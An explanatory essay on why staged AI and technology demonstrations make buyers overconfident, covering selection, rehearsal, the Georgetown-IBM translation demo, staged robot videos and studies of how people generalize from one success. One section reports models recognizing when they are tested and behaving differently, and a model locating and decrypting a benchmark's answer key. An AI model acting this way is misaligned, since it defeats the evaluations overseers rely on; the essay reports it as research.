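# Why impressive demonstrations make organizations overconfident in AI systems

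## What a demonstration is and what a decision to deploy needs

A technology demonstration, or demo, is a prepared showing of a system, meant to convince an audience of what the system can do. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems give demos at product launches, in online videos and in clients' meeting rooms. Many organizations first see an AI system in a demo. Some then buy or deploy it before anyone has measured how it performs on their own tasks, and they can be much more confident in it than its performance justifies.

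A startup's demonstration at an investment company's 2020 technology summit in Jerusalem shows how this might happen. The startup showed a Wi-Fi router that doubled as a radar and could sense how people moved around a room. The sociologist Claude Rosental observed the demonstration, and Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023) published his account in *Tech*, a journal issue about demonstrations. The startup's founder introduced an actor as John, an 80-year-old, though he looked much younger. John walked to a sofa, sat down, got up again and fell over. A screen showed an alert going to his son's phone and a call for an ambulance. This part of the demonstration worked, and it took three minutes and nine seconds.

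### From the stage to daily use

Suppose that the manager of a care home saw this demonstration and liked it. In a controlled test of the same device, testers would write down in advance what counts as a detected fall, stage several hundred falls and several hundred harmless events (a resident dropping heavily into a chair, a dog jumping off the bed), and count every result, including the failures. A pilot is a limited trial in real work, run before a decision on wider use. The home might put the device in ten flats for three months while the night staff kept making their usual rounds. Deployment is routine use in work where the system's errors have consequences. By then every flat has the device and the manager has cut the night rounds, so someone whose fall is missed lies on the floor until morning.

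The manager also has to distinguish the device's capability from its reliability. Capability is what the device can do at least some of the time under favorable conditions. If the demonstration was honest, the device has the capability to detect a fall. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs, varied inputs and ordinary faults, such as a room with two people in it, a resident with a walking frame, or a dropped connection. Neither guarantees the other. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 AI models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits.

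Confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate, so that things believed 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues apply this standard to the confidence AI agents state in their own answers, but it applies equally well to people who buy AI systems. If the manager expects the device to catch 95% of falls and it catches 70%, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

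Before deploying it, she would need to know how reliable it is. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, draw on an older branch of engineering to argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the care home, failure might be defined as "no alert within a minute of a fall", with false alarms counted separately. The conditions would cover the kinds of flat, the number of people in them, pets and network quality. The evidence would come from tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it would go out of date whenever the supplier made a significant change to the software. Even a good average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) isn't enough, because in Pan and colleagues' view it measures only capability.

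Suppose a home has 100 flats and ten falls a month. One fall detector catches nine of the ten falls but raises one false alarm per flat per week. With about 430 false alarms a month and only nine real ones, the night staff will soon stop rushing to respond. A rival device also catches nine falls but raises only five false alarms a month in the whole building. The rival is probably worth having, but nobody could tell the two apart in a three-minute demonstration on stage.

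No single success rate is high enough for every deployment. A device that detects 70% of falls is useful alongside the night rounds but dangerous as a replacement for them. The show in Jerusalem gave the manager a reason to investigate the device. She still needs to know how often it fails, what the consequences of each kind of failure are, and who or what will catch the failures.

### Two meanings of "demo effect"

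Engineers use the phrase "demo effect" for the tendency of things to break as soon as someone shows them to an audience, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Eckel and colleagues mention a famous case from 2019, when a metal ball smashed the supposedly bulletproof glass of Tesla's Cybertruck during its presentation.

For buyers, the important effect is a successful demonstration's influence on viewers' confidence. If systems usually performed worse on stage than in ordinary use, audiences would tend to underrate them, and there would be little overconfidence to explain. Live failures do happen, but presenters have every reason to prevent them and can usually rehearse, so the engineers' joke about systems failing on stage is a poor guide to what the typical buyer sees.

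### Experiments, displays and a train crash

The most important distinction here is between an experiment and a display of virtuosity, which the sociologist of science Harry Collins drew in a 1988 article, "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity". People running an experiment don't know what will happen, and even after they have a result they may disagree about whether the work was done properly. That disagreement can go on forever because experimental skill is hard to put into words, as Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. People giving a display of virtuosity have already mastered the procedure in private and know how it will turn out. The two can look identical to an audience, and people who mistake a display for an experiment will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

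Collins's example is a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in massive steel containers called flasks, and checked their strength mainly with scale models. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the Board resisted full-size tests because of the cost, until critics pushed it into them. On 17 July 1984, a 140-tonne locomotive with three carriages hit a 48-tonne flask lying across a test track in Leicestershire at about 100 miles per hour. Two thousand spectators watched from grandstands, and national television showed the crash live. The train was wrecked. The flask lost 0.29 of its 100 pounds per square inch of internal pressure, according to Garside's *Operation Smash Hit!*. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that people who still had doubts were "not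 going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, interpret this as a claim that the test had shown the flasks to be safe.

Guests could have read most of the outcome before the crash. In the CEGB's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure and data pack for the day, the Board expressed total confidence that the flask would emerge unscathed and said that "the locomotive will be destroyed." It also printed a timetable of the impact in thousandths of a second. Its engineers had calculated that the crash would put about half as much peak force on the flask as the standard regulatory test, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface. The flask had stayed sealed every time they crashed scale models, and a full-size flask had passed the drop test in March.

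The measurements confirmed the engineers' view. Blythe, Hart and colleagues report in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* that the peak force was 29 meganewtons in the crash and 75 in the drop. The crash that the public remembers therefore subjected the flask to less than half the peak force of the largely forgotten drop test.

None of this makes the crash a trick. The Board wrote in its brochure that the event was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise", though it expected to gain some data. It also had a strong case, built on more than a hundred tests of components, models and other pieces in a four-year programme that cost about £4 million. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, remark that people remember this work much less well than the collision, but it provided most of the evidence. The crash involved one flask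 and one kind of accident. The flask had a new forged design that the Board was bringing in to replace its older flasks, so viewers who worried about the older type learned little about it directly. The crash was also over in about five seconds, so it couldn't show how a flask would withstand half an hour in a fire at 800°C, which the international rules also cover.

Someone watching an AI demonstration is in a worse position than the television audience of 1984. The CEGB had run its hundred tests and was willing to discuss them. A software buyer often can't tell whether a smooth demonstration was preceded by a hundred tests or none, because it would look much the same either way.

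Some public demonstrations of AI are experiments. Eckel and colleagues describe the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol as a demonstration in the form of a competition. DeepMind could prepare its program but couldn't control how Lee Sedol played, so AlphaGo's win gave spectators good reason to raise their opinion of it, at least as a Go player. How much an audience can learn from a demonstration depends on whether the system could have failed in front of them, and whether they would have heard about it if it had failed the week before.

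### What demonstrations are for

Demonstrations are seldom meant mainly as tests, so it would be unfair to criticize them for testing poorly. Wally Smith, who studied how people demonstrate business software, called such occasions a "theatre of use". Perriam (2018), in *Theatres of Failure*, quotes his comparison with a vacuum-cleaner salesman in someone's living room. Both the salesman and the householder understand that he is showing how somebody would clean the floor, not really cleaning it. Smith calls the result "a presentable copy of the messy private experiment". Sometimes the product being demonstrated is unfinished. Perriam also describes the work of Catelijne Coopmans, who joined a medical-imaging software company as a researcher and saw demonstrations altered to hide that some features didn't exist yet or weren't good enough to show.

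Rosental's observations at a summit in Jerusalem show why people stage demonstrations. The summit had more than 23,000 registered participants, including 470 venture capitalists and representatives of 600 multinational companies, and one session was titled "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow". Entrepreneurs used their demos to find investors, partners and clients, and investors used them to decide whom to back. Journalists got good pictures, politicians could associate themselves with progress, and the company that ran the summit could show off its portfolio. The fall detector demo served all of these people whether or not the device would have worked in John's real flat.

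Demonstrations can also bring groups with different interests into agreement. Suchman, Trigg and Blomberg (2002), in *Working Artefacts*, describe the prototype, an early working version of a product, as a way to align a technology's developers with its future users. *Is Seeing Believing?* reports that carefully staged showings of high-definition television in 1981 and 1982 played a part in setting technical standards. Such agreement may be exactly what a young technology needs, but it is a mistake to treat it later as a measurement of how well the technology works.

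### A claim that could turn out to be false

Stories about overconfident buyers are by themselves weak evidence that buyers are generally overconfident, because people often misjudge new systems in both directions. If three managers expect success rates of 90%, 75% and 60% from a system that then succeeds 75% of the time, two of them are wrong by 15 points, but the average error is zero. A journalist who wrote only about the manager who expected 90% would describe a real mistake but wrongly suggest that the managers were overconfident on average.

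The claim that demonstrations inflate confidence has to be tested across many decisions. The error in each decision is the success rate the organization expected minus the rate it got, or would have got had it deployed the system. If demonstrations systematically inflate confidence, the average error will be clearly above zero, and higher than among similar organizations that decided without a demonstration. If the average is close to zero, the overconfident cases are noise. If it is below zero, organizations are too skeptical.

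A measure of overconfidence has to include systems that organizations turned down. This matters a great deal with AI because progress has been so fast that people who dismissed a demonstration have often been proved wrong, sometimes within a year. Their underestimates should count as negative errors in the average. Each judgment also has to be tied to a specific version of the system, since a skeptic can be right about the product demonstrated and wrong about its successor.

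For a full record of this kind, organizations would have to write down their expectations before deploying and measure results afterwards, for rejected systems as well as adopted ones. This is demanding, and most of the available evidence covers separate steps between a demonstration and daily use.

Presenters select, rehearse and stage what the audience sees. Viewers then generalize from one impressive success to tasks that nobody showed them, and they treat one good run as if it settled what would happen over thousands. As the news moves up through an organization, it reaches people who are further from the details and tend to be more certain, an effect Collins describes as "distance lends enchantment". Confident managers set budgets and deadlines that are too optimistic, and other organizations copy the commitment. Pilots and early rollouts are the first real chance to find the error.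 If nobody finds it then, the people who use the system every day have to, and they may check its output too seldom to notice how often it is wrong.

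## How demonstrations are selected, rehearsed and staged

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, officials and journalists. The operator who punched the sentences onto cards knew no Russian. The system, which IBM had built with linguists at Georgetown University, had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, called it "an unqualified success". Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the project, predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact."

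The press was delighted. Plumb (1954) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could translate. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, judges this to be probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

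Nobody hid how small the system was, and newspapers reported its 250 words and six rules. Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Readers were much less likely to notice how closely the team had fitted the system to the demonstration sentences.

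### How the sixty sentences came to work

The linguists wrote the Russian sentences first, according to IBM. They then worked out which codes to attach to the dictionary entries so that the rules would produce the right English. Before anyone programmed the computer, they gave the sentences and instructions to people in Washington who knew no Russian and who got the right translations by hand. IBM still told reporters, as if it were a finding, that the six rules "were enough to cover all the words in all the sentences", although the linguists' preparation had made that almost certain.

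*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the program worked. For the Russian stem "ugl-", the dictionary held two meanings, "angle" and "coal", and a code that made the program check the next entry. The program printed "angle" if the ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". This was a real procedure for choosing between meanings, but the dictionary gave each Russian item at most two English equivalents, and the team picked ones that sounded idiomatic in the chosen sentences. The dictionary also stored verbs whole, in only the forms those sentences needed ("they prepare", "is prepared"), so the program never had to process verb endings. The sentences included no negatives or questions, and none had more than one clause.

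Hutchins doesn't think the whole demonstration was a deception. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "They obtain copper out of ore". With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences of the same shape. The more varied sentences on other topics, which impressed the journalists, depended on entries and codes that the team had designed for this one occasion. Nearly all the newspapers quoted the same three, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", and Hutchins notes that IBM had highlighted all three in its press release. So the public judged the system by three sentences that IBM had picked from the roughly sixty the linguists wrote for the demonstration.

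The operator's ignorance of Russian also impressed people. It was good evidence that she wasn't secretly translating, but it didn't show whether the machine could translate a sentence the linguists hadn't prepared.

Other researchers in the field were scornful, and some thought the computer must have stored the English sentences whole. The program actually assembled its output from stems and endings, but they were right not to expect much of it on other text.

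### What followed

Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and eventually it did. Hutchins reports that Georgetown got no official support until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation awarded a grant with money that came from the Central Intelligence Agency. By then Soviet researchers, who had read about the New York event, had built a prototype, and their interest seems to have prompted the grant. More than twenty people joined the Georgetown project. They studied the coding of the 1954 system for a few months and then abandoned it. This is probably the best evidence of how little the demonstration had proved about translation in general, because they had the code, the money and good reason to extend the system.

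Ten years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, reviewed the field. Its report (ALPAC, 1966) printed samples from four current systems, all translating the same passage about space biology. One was essentially the Georgetown system, by then installed at a European laboratory in Italy. It left many Russian words untranslated and rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The report then printed some of the 1954 sentences, which were much more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". It put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks US machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million.

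The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and its report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. The Georgetown project had already lost its funding in 1963. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that only a few US institutions still had projects, and that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations it reviewed, but its comparison with 1954 was unfair, as Hutchins points out. The later systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 system only had to translate sentences selected for it. Enthusiasts in 1954 had treated those sentences as typical output and concluded that the problem was nearly solved. When skeptics used them as a baseline in 1966, a decade of work on a much harder task looked like a decline.

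Machine translation did arrive, but several decades later than Dostert predicted. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports on an annual competition in which professional annotators score translations. Human translations were in the top-scoring group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The organizers had deliberately kept the most difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts, which is the opposite of what the Georgetown team did. Even the best systems had trouble with nonstandard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

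*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank translations. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may have preferred translations that stay close to the original. Still, anyone who concluded from ALPAC that machines would never translate well was badly wrong.

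### How selection destroys evidence

How much should one successful run change a viewer's mind? Suppose that a system is either strong, in which case it succeeds at a task 95% of the time, or weak, in which case it succeeds 30% of the time. Before the demonstration, a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

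odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if strong ÷ chance of the evidence if weak)

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the buyer picks the task herself and watches the only attempt, a success multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. The new odds are about 0.79, a probability of 44%, so she is right to be more than twice as confident as before.

Now suppose that the company recorded ten attempts and showed her the best one. She sees exactly the same thing, but the evidence is now that at least one attempt out of ten succeeded. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

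1 − (1−p)^n

For the weak system this is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. For the strong system it is almost exactly 100%. The buyer therefore learns almost nothing from watching a flawless run, because it raises the odds that the system is strong by a factor of only 1.03 and leaves the probability at about 20%.

| Attempts made, with only the best one shown | Chance that a weak system yields a success to show | Chance that the system is strong, given the success |
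|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 28% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 20% |

The first retakes do most of the damage. A single retake removes almost half of what the buyer would have gained, and few presenters would consider it dishonest.

The company can judge the system much better, because it saw all ten attempts. If nine succeeded, the same calculation gives a 99.8% chance that the system is strong. If three succeeded, the system is almost certainly weak. The company leaves this information out when it picks one run to show.

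The buyer usually doesn't know how many attempts there were. If she thinks she is equally likely to have seen the only attempt or the best of ten, a success should raise her confidence in the system to about 28%. It is reasonable for her to be somewhat more interested after seeing an impressive video of unknown origin, but still to expect disappointment.

Rehearsed inputs can be more misleading than retakes, because a program that works only on its prepared sentences will succeed on them however often anyone repeats the demonstration. Someone who watched the Georgetown system translate "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" a hundred times would have learned no more about how it handled other sentences than someone who watched it once.

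Selection matters much less when a weak system would almost never succeed. If the weak system's success rate were 0.1% instead of 30%, the best of ten attempts would still raise the buyer's confidence from 20% to about 96%. A correct proof of a hard theorem is just as correct if the system failed a hundred times first. One way skeptics have underestimated AI is by dismissing every selected example as cherry-picked. A cherry-picked success can show that a system has a capability that earlier systems lacked, though it is a very poor guide to reliability.

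### From chosen inputs to fabrication

Salespeople normally choose favorable inputs for a demonstration because they are trying to sell the product. Fraud is the other extreme, and most of the well-known AI cases fall somewhere between the two.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through Californian streets and parking. Tesla stated in the opening titles that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the video in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. He said that the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping, and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. One car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show that it could park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said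 the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016.

The car did drive the route, so the video was evidence of a capability. But a prospective buyer could have learned more from the autonomous test driving figures that Tesla had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. For 2016, Tesla reported 550 miles and 182 disengagements, which are occasions when the driver took over or the system gave up control. That is about one disengagement every three miles.

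Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model relied on editing. In the video, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures, and Gemini seems to watch and chat in real time. Bloomberg soon reported that Google had given the model still images and written prompts. In one scene, the person silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. The actual prompt, which Google showed in a blog post about making the video, presented all three gestures together and included the words "Hint: it's a game." Google said that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened, and noted in the video's description that it had reduced the delays.

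Gemini did recognize the game, but from a much easier version of the problem than viewers thought they were seeing. Viewers who felt cheated could then easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the technology was fake too. In May 2024 Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that talked about live video, and stated that it had filmed the demonstration in real time, with each part in a single take. Within about a year and a half of the staged 2023 video, ordinary users could point a phone camera at things and discuss them with Gemini.

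In demonstrations of humanoid robots, a person out of view is often controlling the robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that Optimus couldn't yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. People operated them remotely for much of the event, and one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it that day.

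The robotics company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025. It let Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal try the robot, and a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to begin deliveries in 2026, with remote operators guiding the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

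A demonstration of a remotely operated robot shows how well its motors, hands and balance work, but it is no evidence that the software can decide what to do, which is what most of the audience think they are seeing. The robot may still be a sensible product, and its operators can collect the data that engineers need to train an autonomous version. Buyers also need to know about the operators, who must be paid and can see inside the customer's home.

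Staging a demonstration can easily become fraud. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed purchases in the app automatically. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. An investor trying out the app would have seen little difference between a purchase made by software and one made by a hidden worker.

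### Do audiences correct for selection?

Several of these presenters disclosed something in a video description, a follow-up post or an answer to a question. Disclosure helps only if it makes viewers less confident, and experiments suggest that it often doesn't. Psychologists and economists call this failure selection neglect, which means treating chosen examples as if they were drawn at random.

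Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, studied companies that run many investment funds and advertise a few of them. The median advertised fund ranked between the 79th and the 100th percentile for performance, depending on the comparison. In experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to a company's advertised results as if those funds were typical of the company, and an ordinary advertisement made people more willing to invest. People corrected for the selection only when the advertisement made it clear.

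The professionals surely knew that companies don't advertise their worst funds, but they didn't apply this knowledge to the figures in front of them. Their failure is the most worrying part for anyone who hopes experienced buyers will see through a demonstration.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they know exactly how the selection works. Participants had to estimate the average of several numbers. They saw one number, guessed whether the average was high or low, and then saw only the other numbers that agreed with their guess. Because they knew this rule, they could work out roughly what the missing numbers were. If a participant had guessed "high" and two numbers were missing, both had to be low.

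Many participants averaged only the numbers they could see, others corrected almost perfectly, and relatively few fell in between. Enke found that a hint directing attention to the missing numbers reduced the error considerably, so many of those who got it wrong could do the reasoning but hadn't thought to. This fits with Koehler and Mercer's findings. The people who correct for selection are mostly those who thought of the missing cases themselves or had them pointed out.

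Film releases provide similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) estimated from 1,303 films that withholding a film from critics raised its US box office revenue by 20–30%. Some filmgoers evidently didn't treat the absence of reviews as bad news.

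None of these studies used AI demonstrations, and a company spending millions on software has more reason to be careful than someone choosing a film. It can also ask questions, which participants in an experiment usually can't. But it has to think to ask how many attempts there were and who chose the inputs, because just knowing that vendors show their products at their best doesn't seem to be enough.

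### Models that recognize a test

So far, people have done the selecting. Some AI models can now detect that they are probably in a test, which can distort the evidence even when the testers are honest.

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how the cars ran on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately. A language model could learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contains many descriptions of AI tests and training rewards good behavior in situations that resemble them.

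AI models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models can also act differently when they recognize a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more common when they altered it to treat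 the situation as real. Some of the improvement was probably due to test recognition, but it's hard to say how much.

In 2026, models recognizing tests began to interfere with safety assessments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it reported that Apollo had tested an early version but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its behavior matches what its developers intend) without a lot more experimental work.

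The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* in 2026. The institute placed four models in simulated jobs as coding assistants at an AI company to check whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them to. A model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognize one.

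Capability tests have a related problem. In March 2026 Anthropic described two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a difficult web-search question, identified it as possibly coming from a benchmark. The model then worked out which benchmark it was, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. Its final answers were correct, but they weren't evidence of the search ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

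If a model can recognize when it is being tested, this undermines demonstrations of good conduct more than demonstrations of skill. Recognizing a test won't enable a model to write a program it otherwise couldn't, but a model that would misbehave in real use can behave well during the test, just as a driver who habitually speeds can slow down near a police car.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 40% of real situations of some kind but never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. It will pass any one test 96% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a perfectly safe model, which always passes. If recognizing one test were independent of recognizing the others, a long series of tests would solve the problem, because the unsafe model would have only about a 2% chance of passing a hundred in a row. But if all hundred tests contain the same giveaway,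 such as implausibly convenient evidence of a crime in an employee's inbox, the model may recognize and pass every one.

A model that recognizes a test isn't necessarily hiding dangerous behavior. It may behave exactly as it would have anyway, and most well-behaved models may be well behaved for good reasons. But an AI agent that refuses to leak a customer's data during a sales presentation may have recognized the setting as a demonstration, so the refusal doesn't show a buyer how the agent would behave in ordinary use.

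## How people generalize from one impressive success

Even an audience that sees an honest, unselected run has watched the system do only one task, and it wants to know about hundreds of others. A law firm that watches a model summarize a contract wants to know how well the model will handle the firm's own contracts, and probably also letters and court filings, which the demonstration didn't include. The firm has to generalize because it can't test every task in advance.

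Generalizing from a single case is sometimes reasonable. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known island. The students were told that a sample of a rare element, "floridium", conducts electricity, that a bird called a "shreeble" is blue, and that a man from a local tribe is obese. They then estimated what percentage of the others would be the same. For floridium the most common answer was 100%, even among students who had heard about only one sample. Students were more cautious about blue birds and obese men, even when they had heard about 20 cases out of 20. This was sensible, since samples of an element behave alike and people's weights vary.

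How far a buyer generalizes from a demonstration depends on how uniform she expects the AI system's performance to be. Ordinary software encourages her to expect uniformity, since a calculator that multiplies two long numbers correctly will almost certainly multiply two others correctly. Language models are much less uniform. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" of high error, where a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Such a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because users have to find out where it is reliable.

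Nisbett and colleagues credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with suggesting that people expect a short job interview to provide a "hologram" of the candidate, when it is a small sample of what the candidate says and does. People can easily make the same mistake after using a piece of software for twenty minutes.

### Performance and competence

In his 2017 essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions", the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how people see an AI system perform a task and mistakenly infer that it has the competence a person would need to do the same. For example, someone who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far a person can throw one. An image-captioning program of the time could produce the caption but couldn't answer either question.

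People can overestimate a program even when it is reliable at the task they saw it do. For example, a program could caption every Frisbee photograph correctly and still be useless for answering any other question about Frisbees.

Brooks's example is out of date, since current models answer such questions easily, but the gap between performance and competence still appears elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", Mancoridis and colleagues' (2025) term for cases where a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For instance, a model might define "metaphor" correctly but do badly at identifying which texts contain one.

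Vision provides a more extreme case. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the connected components in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. These results date from July 2026 and cover one kind of weakness, and newer models may do much better. But a buyer who had just watched either model write a complicated program would hardly have expected such low scores, because a person who could write the program could also do the puzzles.

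### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalize this kind of inference as a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). This is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′. People then use the model for the questions where this probability is high enough. A model's record in practice therefore depends both on its abilities and on which questions people choose to give it after seeing its earlier answers.

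A more capable model can therefore end up with lower accuracy. In an example from the paper, one model can only do arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users see that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it just the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. They see the second model solve a multivariable problem, conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, or 67%.

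Whether those users are worse off depends on how much harm errors do. The second model gives them 100 more correct answers and 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does less harm than that, the second model is better, and if it does more, the first is.

To find out how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to prompt a change.

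People generalized in fairly regular ways. The researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict when people would change their minds. It scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would often affect people's confidence about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't affect their confidence about arithmetic.

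Some generalizations that seemed sensible turned out to be wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their answers. The score for one question is:

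y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's confidence that it is right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α). An α of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 to a threshold of 99%. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The results for four of the eight models were:

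| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly.

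The reversal appears in the data but is very small. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. Wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones at that threshold, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. The scores imply that people gave those questions slightly more than a 60% chance of a right answer whichever model they were judging, and only a percentage point or two more for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The beliefs were also predicted by BERT, each after a single observed answer, and anyone who needs 99% confidence before using a model would presumably look at more answers than that.

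These models are also old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the study with newer ones. The general point holds for any model whose errors are hard to foresee, but the study is not evidence that today's best models are worse in high-stakes use than weaker ones.

### Human projection

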